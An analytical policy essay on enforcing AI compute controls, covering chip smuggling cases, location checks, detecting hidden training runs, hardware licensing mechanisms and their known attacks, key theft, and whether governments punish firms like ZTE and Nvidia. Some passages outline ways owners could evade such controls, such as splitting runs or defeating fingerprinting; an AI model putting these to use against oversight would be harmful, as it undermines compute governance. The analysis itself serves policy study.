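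Public records can also identify particular buyers, but only for small amounts. C4ADS, an American non-profit, found records of Chinese research institutions buying 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It traced another $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

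Nvidia has played the problem down. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. That claim was hard to maintain after Hsu pleaded guilty, and even harder after Sun did. By December 2026 Huang was making the narrower claim to Congress that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. According to Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, Nvidia also argues that smuggled servers tend not to last because they get no official support or software updates. The lack of support may well reduce the servers' value, but it can't be much of a deterrent, since Chinese buyers have kept paying for them in large numbers.

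### Too few inspectors

CNAS partly blames the uncertainty on a lack of resources at BIS. Its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, even though the bureau took on many new duties after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia, which most of these shipments passed through. The bureau's entire budget that year was about $191 million, well under half the value of the servers that Super Micro's intermediary allegedly diverted in a few weeks. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026.

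More officers would help, but a visit takes time to arrange and often requires the host government's consent. That gives the company time to prepare, as the dummy servers show. A better-funded bureau would also need to change how it inspects, for example by arriving at short notice and making the chips run a signed test.

People who already know about violations are a cheaper source of information. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information and protect them from retaliation. For a penalty as large as Applied Materials', the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million, which could persuade an employee to report a violation even if doing so ended their career. The government would pay nothing for tips that didn't lead to a fine.

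Such a reward scheme would have had many potential informants in the Super Micro case, including the people who built thousands of replicas, rented the warehouses and repacked the real servers, as well as the staff who doubted the orders. Singapore's case began with a tip even without a reward.

The bill would work less well against small front companies. The US attorney in Houston described one, Hao Global, as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources". A share of a fine that the government can't collect is worth nothing, so the best-informed person in such a company may have little financial reason to report it. Rewards are more useful where the chips come from a large supplier that the government can fine for ignoring the warning signs.

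### What a location check would have caught

A location check times a chip's signed reply to a server. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have failed such a check even with the right serial numbers on them, because they could not have sent a signed reply. If the real servers were running in China, their replies would have reached a server in Southeast Asia too late to pass.

But a server still in its box doesn't respond to a location check either. Company-1 supposedly kept many of its servers in warehouses, so it could have blamed every failed check on servers it hadn't installed yet. A location rule therefore needs a deadline for switching on each chip. With a 60-day deadline, Company-1 would have faced questions about its first large orders long before its purchases reached $2.5 billion. The early shipments would already have been in China by then, but the check would have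 protected the later ones.

The other cases would have gone differently:

- Hao Global bought its chips from an American supplier. The Chip Security Act would not cover that domestic sale. The chips would have escaped the check unless Nvidia had put it in every chip it sold.
- Janford Realtor allegedly exported A100s, which are older than the H100s used to demonstrate the method. It's unclear whether the same check would work on them.
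- Earthmade's servers went to Malaysia first. A check tied to Kuala Lumpur should have failed once they reached China, provided the exporter had registered them.
- The servers at Kuala Lumpur airport were in transit and switched off. A customs officer who opened the shipment found them sooner than any signal could have.

A failed check would not have shown who meant to break the law in any of these cases. The buyer might have lied to an honest exporter, or a thief might have stolen the servers from an honest buyer. Investigators would still need the invoices, messages and payments to prove a wilful violation.

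A failed check can still make intent much easier to prove later. Suppose a sales director receives a report on 1 June that 400 chips have missed their deadline, then approves the sale of another 2,000 to the same customer on 15 June. The first sale may have been an honest mistake, but the director can't credibly claim to have had no warning before the second. For this to work, the report has to go to both a named person and BIS. Super Micro's staff placed holds that served as similar warnings, but the holds stayed inside the company, where the accused managers could allegedly have them removed.

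### Would a hidden training run be easier to find?

A training run leaves fewer traces outside the company than a smuggled shipment does. A shipment passes through customs, and its buyer and seller each keep records. A company can carry out an unlawful training run on chips it bought legally, in a publicly known building, without falsifying any invoices.

A run of 10^26 FLOP is expensive, but its cost is hard to tell from that of lawful work. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a single chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, so the run takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $140 million, close to the value of the chips in Operation Gatekeeper. A company that spends $2 billion a year on compute could hide the run among its experiments and customer services, and its electricity bill would be about the same either way.

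If the developer publishes the finished model, outsiders can examine it for traces of the chips used to train it. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported traces of restricted chips in six models from four Chinese companies. A developer starts training by filling the model with random numbers, and the chip divides this job among its processor cores. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 cores, and its newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. The same starting seed therefore produces a different arrangement of numbers on each type, and some of that arrangement survives training.

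The researchers searched for the chip type and seed that would reproduce the surviving pattern. Their method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, and the matches for the six models were far stronger than chance would explain. This is good evidence about where the starting numbers came from, but it only suggests that Blackwell chips also did the training. A developer who knew about the method could generate the starting numbers on a different machine.

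The fingerprint doesn't show that anyone broke the law. The researchers say it can't establish where the chips were or how the companies got access to them. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* points out that Chinese companies could apparently rent Blackwell chips abroad legally. The method also works only on models with published weights.

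Published weights also say little about whether a run crossed a compute threshold. A common estimate of training compute is:

6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 50 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for each token, or piece of text) on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10^25. Training it on 35 trillion tokens takes about 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold. An outsider can count the parameters in the published file, but usually has to take the developer's word for the number of tokens.

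Inspections could be more effective if the chips kept their own records. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep enough information about each run for an inspector to check that the fingerprint came from a declared run. The inspector would only need to examine a sample of the chips. If a company secretly used 20,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 20 chips would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8^20) of including at least one that took part.

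That calculation works only if the inspector has a complete list of the company's chips. If the company runs the model on 20,000 unlisted, smuggled chips, the chance of detection is zero. Shavit's proposal therefore also requires governments to track chips through the supply chain. Unless they can find diverted shipments, they can't rule out training runs on those chips.

Once discovered, a hidden training run would probably be easier to pin on someone than chip smuggling. Smuggled chips pass through shell companies in several countries, and each owner can blame the next. A large training run has one developer, and its computers usually record which account started the job, when it ran and who extended it. But the developer controls those records and can delete them. A compute rule should therefore require developers to keep the logs for several years and store a copy with an outside auditor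 or cloud provider, and should make destroying the logs a crime.

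## Can chip controls withstand the chip's owner?

A developer that owns its chips can open its own servers, just as it can delete its own training logs. It keeps the chips in a locked building, may employ hardware designers, and can work on a chip for as long as it takes. A control that only delays tampering is not enough, because nobody will interrupt the owner. If the first attempt ruins a chip, the owner can buy another and try again. The control has to hold for the chip's whole working life, perhaps four or five years, against methods that nobody had thought of when engineers designed it.

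A breakable control can still be useful, but how useful depends heavily on whether breaking it on one chip breaks it on all of them. Suppose engineers spend $20 million finding a software flaw that works on every chip of the same model. For a cluster of 20,000 chips, that is $1,000 per chip. If technicians instead have to work on each chip for two days, the same cluster takes 40,000 working days, or a year's work for about 160 people, any of whom could report it.

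### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari's April 2026 survey covers 20 proposed mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates each on a four-point scale. Some mechanisms have several ratings, because a simple version may be ready long before one that resists a determined attacker.

| Function | Ready now | Needs engineering | Needs research | Speculative |
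|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud billing records; recognising AI training from usage data; power monitoring; trade data | Customer checks; software location checks; chip registries | Metering inside the chip | None |
| Verification | Physical inspection | Attestation with commercial hardware | Proof of how a developer trained a model; FlexHEG; attestation that resists states | Joint approval of a training run by several parties |
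| Enforcement | Cloud cut-offs; export controls; licensing based on reports | Full controls on chip production; outside limits on cluster size | Off-switches; remote disablement; licences that the chip enforces | Networking limits inside the chip |

The mechanisms that are ready now monitor or restrict the company, the building or the shipment, so none of them depends on a chip resisting its owner. Even so, some work only with honest users. For example, software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power and network use with 95% accuracy, but Ansari found no systematic test against customers who disguise their work.

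Ansari is more pessimistic than Petrie, who estimated that existing chips could support operating licences within a year. They differ mostly because they apply different standards. Petrie accepts that a physical attack could defeat the firmware design, while Ansari asks what would hold up under an international treaty. Ansari also took the more cautious view wherever his sources disagreed. His ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, and he acknowledges that chip companies or intelligence agencies may have got further in private.

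### Companies, armed groups and states

Whether a control is secure depends on who is attacking it, so Ansari considers three kinds of adversary.

Commercial companies would mostly look for weaknesses in software or rearrange their work to avoid detection. Signed firmware and a secure start-up process can stop much of this, and the H100 already has both. But according to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, Nvidia built these features to isolate cloud customers from one another, and they don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

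Well-funded groups in countries that leave them alone could also attack selected chips physically, using equipment that anyone can buy. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter it. Ansari thinks even a state could not do this to thousands of chips one at a time. He worries more about a state secretly changing the design or the manufacturing process, because that would affect every chip in the production run.

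He concludes that a control should make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and armed groups, and should leave evidence when a state tampers with it. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals for this kind of evidence. A seal can't stop anyone from opening a container, but the next inspector can see that someone did.

Both parts of this standard are harder to meet than they sound. A developer that expects to gain $1 billion from an unlawful run on 20,000 chips could spend almost $50,000 per chip on defeating the control and still profit, if it ignored the risk of punishment. That is more than an H100 costs. Evidence of tampering is useful only if an inspector sees it, and no inspector will see smuggled chips in a country that doesn't admit inspectors.

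Two newer designs try to make physical attacks harder. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each able to stop part of it, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari doubts that circuits this small leave enough room for protection against physical attack. FlexHEG instead puts its defences in one enclosure, which is easier to strengthen but fails completely if someone gets through it. Nobody has manufactured either design or tested it against physical attack.

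The throttling circuits that Ma and Forzani simulated don't help settle whether chip controls can withstand the chip's owner. Ma and Forzani allow for an adversary with physical access to the chip, but assume that this adversary can't alter the circuits.

### What researchers have broken

The trusted execution environment is the closest thing to such a control in wide commercial use. It is a part of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. Intel and AMD sell it mainly to cloud customers who don't want to have to trust their provider. Since 2025, several research teams have shown that it can fail against someone who controls the server.

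In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted protected data from recent Intel and AMD server processors, including keys used to prove that a processor is genuine. They needed physical access to the server. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could use stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's protection for data on its AI chips. Intel reiterated that such physical attacks are out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD does not plan a fix for the same reason (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

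Researchers reported two more weaknesses in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes work at ETH Zurich showing that a server's operator could forge attestation reports on AMD processors without physical access. AMD has issued firmware updates for the flaw. In September, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported another weakness in Intel and AMD processors. To exploit it, an attacker must control the server and attach a physical device to it.

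None of these teams defeated an operating licence inside an AI chip, so the findings don't prove that one would fail. But a data centre's owner has the access these teams needed. Intel can reasonably exclude physical attacks when its customers rent machines in a guarded building from a company with a reputation to protect, but under a compute rule, the control has to resist the building's owner.

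A legislator could therefore require chipmakers to treat the owner as an attacker. Chipmakers can do more than they promise. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers fixes for another flaw that requires physical access to exploit, even though AMD considered that flaw out of scope too.

A firmware fix helps only if the owner installs it, and an owner who benefits from the flaw won't. If the authority renewed operating licences only for chips with current firmware, an owner who refused the fix could exploit the flaw for at most one more licence period, unless the flaw also let the owner fake the chip's firmware version or bypass the licence check.

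Attestation also doesn't show where a chip is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a widely used protocol checks whether a server's software is intact but not which server is at the other end of the connection. If a regulator received a valid attestation from a chip licensed for Malaysia, it would still need a timed reply signed by that particular chip to check that the chip was there.

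### Old chips and other makers

An owner can avoid even a perfect chip control by using chips that don't have it. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such controls, and that chips with them would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in December 2026, these chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

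Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, accepts that older chips will run for years without controls but thinks governments can tolerate this. He thinks a control only has to cover new chips, because the uncovered share will shrink. He notes that the Montreal Protocol and the phase-out of leaded petrol also allowed long transitions while new products met stricter standards.

The comparison with the Montreal Protocol is imperfect because old AI chips can work together. Each old refrigerator does a little damage, so the total falls steadily as people replace them, but old chips amounting to even 2% of the world's stock could be enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett (2026) similarly warns in *The Closing Window* that the absolute number of untracked chips matters as well as their share, and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Gomes is right that waiting makes the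 problem worse, since every year of sales without controls adds to the old stock.

Chips from makers outside the scheme cause the same difficulty, and it won't fade as old chips wear out. An American law could cover Nvidia, AMD and Google, but not Chinese designers. Any inconvenience it added to the controlled chips would make uncontrolled ones more attractive. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip development, while very lax ones let evasion continue. If the model is right, a chip control should burden honest buyers as little as possible.

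### Dividing the work and copying the result

Some controls are designed to detect large clusters, so a developer may avoid them by dividing a training run among small ones. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. One project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Ansari also describes a RAND calculation that the developers of BLOOM, an open model, could in principle have presented its training run of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP.

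Researchers don't know whether decentralised training can keep up with the largest centralised runs. It would weaken networking limits and rules based on cluster size much more than it would weaken operating licences. A licensed chip counts its own operations wherever it is, so dividing a run among ten sites doesn't reduce the total, provided the authority knows that all ten work for the same developer. For clusters that nobody monitors, Barnett suggests limiting total memory to make training a large model on them harder.

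A cap on training compute does little to restrict a model that has already been trained. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. To stop people using a forbidden model, a chip control would have to cover almost every small cluster and examine what each one was running.

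### When a capability needs less compute

If better algorithms cut the compute that a capability needs threefold a year, one that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take a ninth of that in two years:

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

At the H100 speeds used earlier, a 90-day run would then need about 3,600 chips instead of 32,000. After four years it would need about 400, or 50 servers.

Threefold is close to recent estimates, but the uncertainty is large. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a rate of 3.22 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75. At that rate, the requirement after two years would be about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the interval gives a range of 2.2 × 10^24 to 4.2 × 10^25. The rate is only a rough guide to training because it comes from the falling price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a science test, after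 removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

The same paper cites a direct estimate for training, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the requirement falls to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP after two years. Barnett reports estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, which would bring it below 3 × 10^22 FLOP over the same two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured how much more capable models became at a fixed training budget, and found that the fastest yearly gain was 16 times the slowest.

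A group training in secret on a few hundred chips may also gain less from new algorithms than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may come from the move to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes save more compute in large runs, like those of leading companies, than in small ones.

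Efficiency gains most weaken controls that nobody can update. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year, the fixed set of 256 chips that would now need 31 years for a 10^26 FLOP run could train an equally capable model in under five months by the end of 2030. An operating licence is less vulnerable because the authority can reduce each chip's allowance when the owner renews the licence. But each reduction restricts more universities and ordinary businesses. Ansari cites Puri's warning that lowering thresholds far enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt a great deal of harmless work.

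### Who controls the maker?

A company such as Nvidia, a government agency, or both will have to design the chip control, sign its firmware updates and hold the keys that make a licence valid. Enforcing the rule then depends on whoever holds the keys rather than on the cooperation of thousands of chip owners.

A sceptic can say that this only moves Hamilton's problem, because Nvidia is a collective body too. If it builds a weak control, its shareholders will bear the fine, and investigators may find that no single engineer knew enough to be guilty. Nvidia also has a motive to build weak controls, because customers prefer chips without restrictions. A regulator can easily show that a company failed to file a report, but it is much harder to show that engineers could have made a circuit more secure. If a government agency holds the keys instead, the government is policing itself, and the courts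 have no force of their own to make it comply.

Despite these difficulties, makers are probably easier to coerce than owners. There are few of them, and the most important have their headquarters, staff and money within reach of American courts. They have to act before the sale, so a regulator can delay the sale of a new chip until it passes a test. Haydn Belfield proposes something similar in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), where the states that produce the most advanced chips would jointly require security features in all of them.

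A chip maker's violation is also much easier to detect than a developer's. A developer can hide an unlawful training run in one building, but a maker that leaves out a required control leaves it out of every chip it sells, so an inspector can buy one on the open market and check. Hamilton similarly argued for rules that people could break only in public. Inspection works less well against a subtle weakness, which may look like an honest mistake even after someone finds it.

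Relying on a few makers makes failures rarer but much larger. Suppose 1,000 owners have 1,000 chips each, and each owner has a 1% chance of defeating the control each year. On average, 10,000 chips become uncontrolled every year. If one maker controls all million chips and has a 1% chance each year of losing control of them, the average is the same, but all the chips are lost at once, about once every 100 years. For a rule meant to prevent a single catastrophic training run, the years without failures are valuable, because even 10,000 uncontrolled chips could be too many if one developer had them. But a failure by the maker would affect every chip, so the maker must be considerably more reliable than a typical owner. The government only has to inspect one company to find out whether it is.

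The maker also has to keep cooperating for years after the sale. Owners will need security updates, and a maker that has gone bankrupt or lost interest in an old product won't write them. A law could require makers to deposit the source code and spare keys with a public body, though this would create another place they could be stolen from.

### Misuse and theft of the keys

Whoever can refuse a licence can use that power for other purposes. Ansari warns that established AI companies could influence the authority to keep out competitors, and that governments could suppress open research or punish opponents. Misuse could be hard to notice because it need not involve an order. Just as states could defeat a rule under the Articles of Confederation by doing nothing, an official can punish a licence holder by letting the licence expire. For example, an official who dislikes a newspaper's data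 company can delay its renewal until its chips slow down.

The law could reduce this danger by setting a deadline for each decision, renewing licences automatically if the authority misses it, and requiring written reasons for a refusal. Another safeguard is to divide the power to sign licences. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes arrangements ranging from a chip's owner setting its rules alone to a group of states setting them together. Within one country, a chip might accept a licence only if two of three bodies had signed it: the maker, the regulator and an office attached to the courts.

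If each body has an independent 1% chance per year of losing its key to a thief, the chance that a thief gets at least two of the three is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. The arrangement also works when one body is unavailable. But the risks are not independent if two of the bodies answer to the same president, or if all three store their keys with the same security company. Ansari rates joint control as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

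Theft is a realistic risk. In 2022, hackers stole code-signing certificates from Nvidia, and criminals used them to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software. The certificates were for Windows programs, not AI chip firmware, but the theft shows that a leading chip designer can lose its signing credentials.

A stolen licensing key would let a thief issue valid permissions to any number of chips without touching them. The authority might not notice the theft, since copying a key leaves the original in place. Recovery could also be difficult. In Petrie's off-switch design, the manufacturer builds the matching public key permanently into the chip so that an owner can't replace it, but this means the manufacturer can't replace it after a theft either. Chips could include several spare public keys, so that the authority could retire a stolen key, provided it stored the spare private keys somewhere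 else.

### Lawful exceptions and appeals

Even if the hardware works, nobody steals the keys and the authority is honest, some people would object that a rule nobody can disobey leaves no room for a lawful exception. Under ordinary law, a person who breaks a rule in an emergency can explain why afterwards. A prosecutor may decide not to charge them, a jury may acquit them, or a court may find that the rule was invalid. With chip controls, an expired licence slows the chip before anyone has considered the case, and the owner bears the loss while waiting for an appeal.

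The penalty can also fall on people who did nothing wrong and had no part in the dispute. In 2006, a Texas court found that EchoStar's television recorders infringed a patent belonging to TiVo, and ordered EchoStar to disable most of the recorders already in customers' homes. The court could order this only because EchoStar could still switch off recorders it had already supplied. An appeals court suspended the order.

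Supporters of chip controls can answer that a trial comes too late once a dangerous model exists. That is a strong argument for enforcing a cap on the largest training runs in advance, but it doesn't justify stopping a university's chips because it filed a report late.

The objection is also more serious because the controls are imperfect. A state with a good laboratory may be able to defeat a control that a hospital can't, so the rule could restrict the people with the best claim to an exception more than anyone else.

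A small emergency allowance would answer much of the objection. Gomes proposes that chips which miss a compliance check should lose some functions rather than shut down immediately. A legislator could go further and let an owner exceed the limit once by a fixed amount, if a named officer signs for it and the authority is told immediately. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP and the allowance 1% of that, a cluster of 20,000 chips could run for about 35 hours while its owner applied to a court. A developer could abuse the allowance to train a model about 1% past the cap, but an officer would have to sign for the breach.

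## Will governments punish firms and people they depend on?

In 2018 the United States imposed a penalty that nearly closed ZTE, one of the world's largest telecoms companies, then withdrew it within three months. ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, had pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiring to ship American goods to Iran illegally and to obstructing the investigation. It accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, $300 million of which it would owe only if it broke the settlement. The Commerce Department also suspended a harsher penalty, a seven-year ban on American companies supplying ZTE, which would take effect only if ZTE broke the settlement.

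ZTE had also promised to discipline its staff. It dismissed four senior employees as agreed, and told the department that it had reprimanded 35 others or cut their bonuses. It later admitted that this was untrue. In April 2018 the department brought the order into force.

ZTE had about 75,000 employees and could not quickly replace its American chips and software. On 9 May, less than four weeks after the order, it announced that its main operations had stopped. Outcasting was highly effective here and did not require any American official to enter China, because ZTE's suppliers were subject to American courts and obeyed the order.

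Four days later, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business because China had lost too many jobs. He said he had told the Commerce Department to get it done. He also said that ZTE bought many of its parts from American companies. ZTE said it had paid 211 American exporters more than $2.3 billion in 2017. The two governments were negotiating over trade at the time.

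In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow. It also had to replace its board and senior management within 30 days and accept for ten years a compliance team chosen by the Commerce Department. The department lifted the order in July. The Senate had voted 85–10 for a defence bill that would have restored it, but Congress dropped that clause from the final version.

ZTE paid nearly $1.9 billion in all, and its leaders lost their posts. But the US government dropped the penalty it had threatened as soon as the likely damage became clear, and kept only the penalties whose effects it could accept. Replacing ZTE's managers and putting monitors inside the company cost American suppliers nothing, so nobody in Washington had much reason to lobby against those measures.

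### Arthur Andersen and "too big to jail"

American prosecutors already had reason to fear that charging a company could destroy it. In March 2002 they charged Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, with obstructing justice after its staff shredded documents about its client Enron. Clients left within weeks. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies in August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had never worked on Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

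Prosecutors increasingly used deferred prosecution agreements, in which a company pays a penalty and promises reforms, and prosecutors drop the charge if it keeps its promises. The British bank HSBC signed one in December 2012 and paid $1.9 billion, after admitting failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money through it. Prosecutors charged none of its executives. Three months later Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a criminal charge might harm the national economy. Critics called such banks "too big to jail", though Holder later insisted that no bank was.

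The fear that prosecution will destroy a large company, as it did Arthur Andersen, may be exaggerated. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff (2013) found no listed company that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Auditors are also unusually vulnerable because their business depends almost entirely on their reputation. The banks Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 and stayed open, partly because regulators let them keep licences that a conviction could have cost them. A government can therefore often convict a large company without closing it, but only by sparing it consequences that a smaller company might face.

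Prosecutors usually don't charge the managers instead, although doing so would seem to avoid the problem. Garrett (2015), in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, examined 306 deferred prosecution and similar agreements that US federal prosecutors made with American and foreign companies between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of these cases. Dependence on the company can't explain all of this, since many of the companies were not especially important. In some cases, knowledge was probably too scattered for prosecutors to prove anyone's guilt.

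A penalty does little to deter companies that don't believe the government will impose it. Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to be dissolved after only one in 1,000 convictions. Its expected loss per conviction is $500 million. A $3 billion fine imposed after nine in ten convictions has an expected loss of $2.7 billion, more than five times as much, so it is the stronger deterrent. This is a serious problem for the "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar bill, at least for the largest developers.

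### Huang's resignation and return

The US economy depends far more on Nvidia than it ever did on ZTE. The United States is criminally investigating one of Nvidia's customers, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, over possible diversion of AI chips to China. Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed, which bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting any chips.

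Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom some US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and the FBI has assessed that the intelligence does not show she is a Chinese officer or asset (Occhino, 2026, *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*).

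Nvidia's shares fell 24% during Jensen Huang's absence, according to NDTV Profit. Days before he returned, the board's chair said the company did not intend to reinstate him. Trump pressed for his return, and Vice President JD Vance phoned the board to urge it. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vance also offered to make officials available to reassure the directors. The board unanimously reinstated Huang on 23 November. Nvidia said that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident that his return posed no risk to national security.

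The shares rose about 31% that day, their best day since 2003, and the company gained nearly $1 trillion in value. The 24% fall and the 31% rise almost exactly cancel out, since 0.76 × 1.31 is just under 1.

No prosecutor has charged Huang with a crime, and Attorney General Todd Blanche concluded that there was no evidence he had broken any law. The Korea Times' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* reports that the Justice Department had not formally investigated Huang. Its continuing investigations of two Nvidia customers, Megaspeed and Super Micro, had found no sign that Huang knowingly sent restricted technology to China, and Blanche relied on those findings. Nvidia was not a target of either investigation and had supplied documents and interviews. Blanche's conclusion could still change as the investigations continue.

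### What the December hearings established

House committee leaders questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, followed on 2 December, and Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The three sessions produced several admissions about how Nvidia had policed its sales, but no proof that Huang or Nvidia had broken the law.

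Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In a November 2025 interview, he had said that the company had found no diversion. He told the senators that his earlier statement was truthful because Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

But Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed when he gave that interview. Huang dated the decision to June 2025 and said he learned of it only "sometime later", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Teter dated it to October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). A company may stop selling to a customer as a precaution, so the decision doesn't prove that anyone at Nvidia thought Megaspeed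 was smuggling, but it does make Huang's confident public denial look careless at best.

The lawmakers also could not find out who had been responsible for export compliance. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang had named Teter and that Teter had said it wasn't really him. Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Since November 2026, Nvidia has blocked sales to other companies linked to the former Megaspeed executive, but it may not have told the server makers that supply customers in Southeast Asia.

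Teter also testified that he asked BIS enforcement officials about their investigation of Megaspeed at the request of Nvidia executives who had met a Megaspeed lawyer. The officials replied that it would be "highly unusual" to tell him anything. By his account, the officials handling the case kept a proper distance from the company.

In early 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the agency writing the rules, sent Teter draft security conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies, which suggested edits. At Kessler's request, he then presented the companies' position on a call with several US agencies. This account comes from the Republican majority investigating Nvidia. Regulators commonly consult the industries they regulate, but it's unusual for buyers to help edit a security rule meant to restrain them.

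The government also had money at stake. When Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, he said the United States would receive 25% of the proceeds.

### Too important to punish, or nothing to punish?

Huang's resignation suggests that punishing some executives would also harm people who did nothing wrong, although individual liability is attractive partly because it seems to spare them. Nvidia's shareholders lost roughly $1 trillion while he was away, about 4,000 times the penalty that Applied Materials paid for its illegal exports. Those shareholders, including many pension savers, would presumably have suffered a similar loss if a court had jailed him. Governments may therefore find some executives as hard to punish as the firms they lead.

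The way Huang returned also supports that reading. The president and vice president took his side while investigations of Nvidia's customers were still open, and Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do", according to PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026). Prosecutors who later found evidence against Huang would have to contradict their own superiors. Nvidia had also given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. Huang testified that he didn't believe Trump expected anything in return for helping him, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

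Alternatively, there may have been nothing to punish. Export crimes have to be wilful, and nobody has shown publicly that Huang knew of any diversion when Nvidia made a sale. He lost his job over his private conduct and no regulator removed him, so his return did not cancel a legal penalty. If the government declined to charge him for lack of evidence, it was doing what the law requires.

The share price is also weaker evidence than it looks. The new rule on remote access took effect during the same 11 days. Nvidia said in that period that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026). This news may have caused some of the fall. The rise on 23 November may partly reflect relief that the government didn't intend to act against Nvidia, as well as confidence in Huang as a manager.

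The public evidence doesn't support describing Huang as a guilty man who escaped punishment. But the lack of evidence means less when nobody has formally looked for it, and the White House intervened before the Justice Department's customer investigations and the board's own inquiry had finished. The episode shows that the government will act to protect an executive it values, but not whether it would protect one it knew to be guilty.

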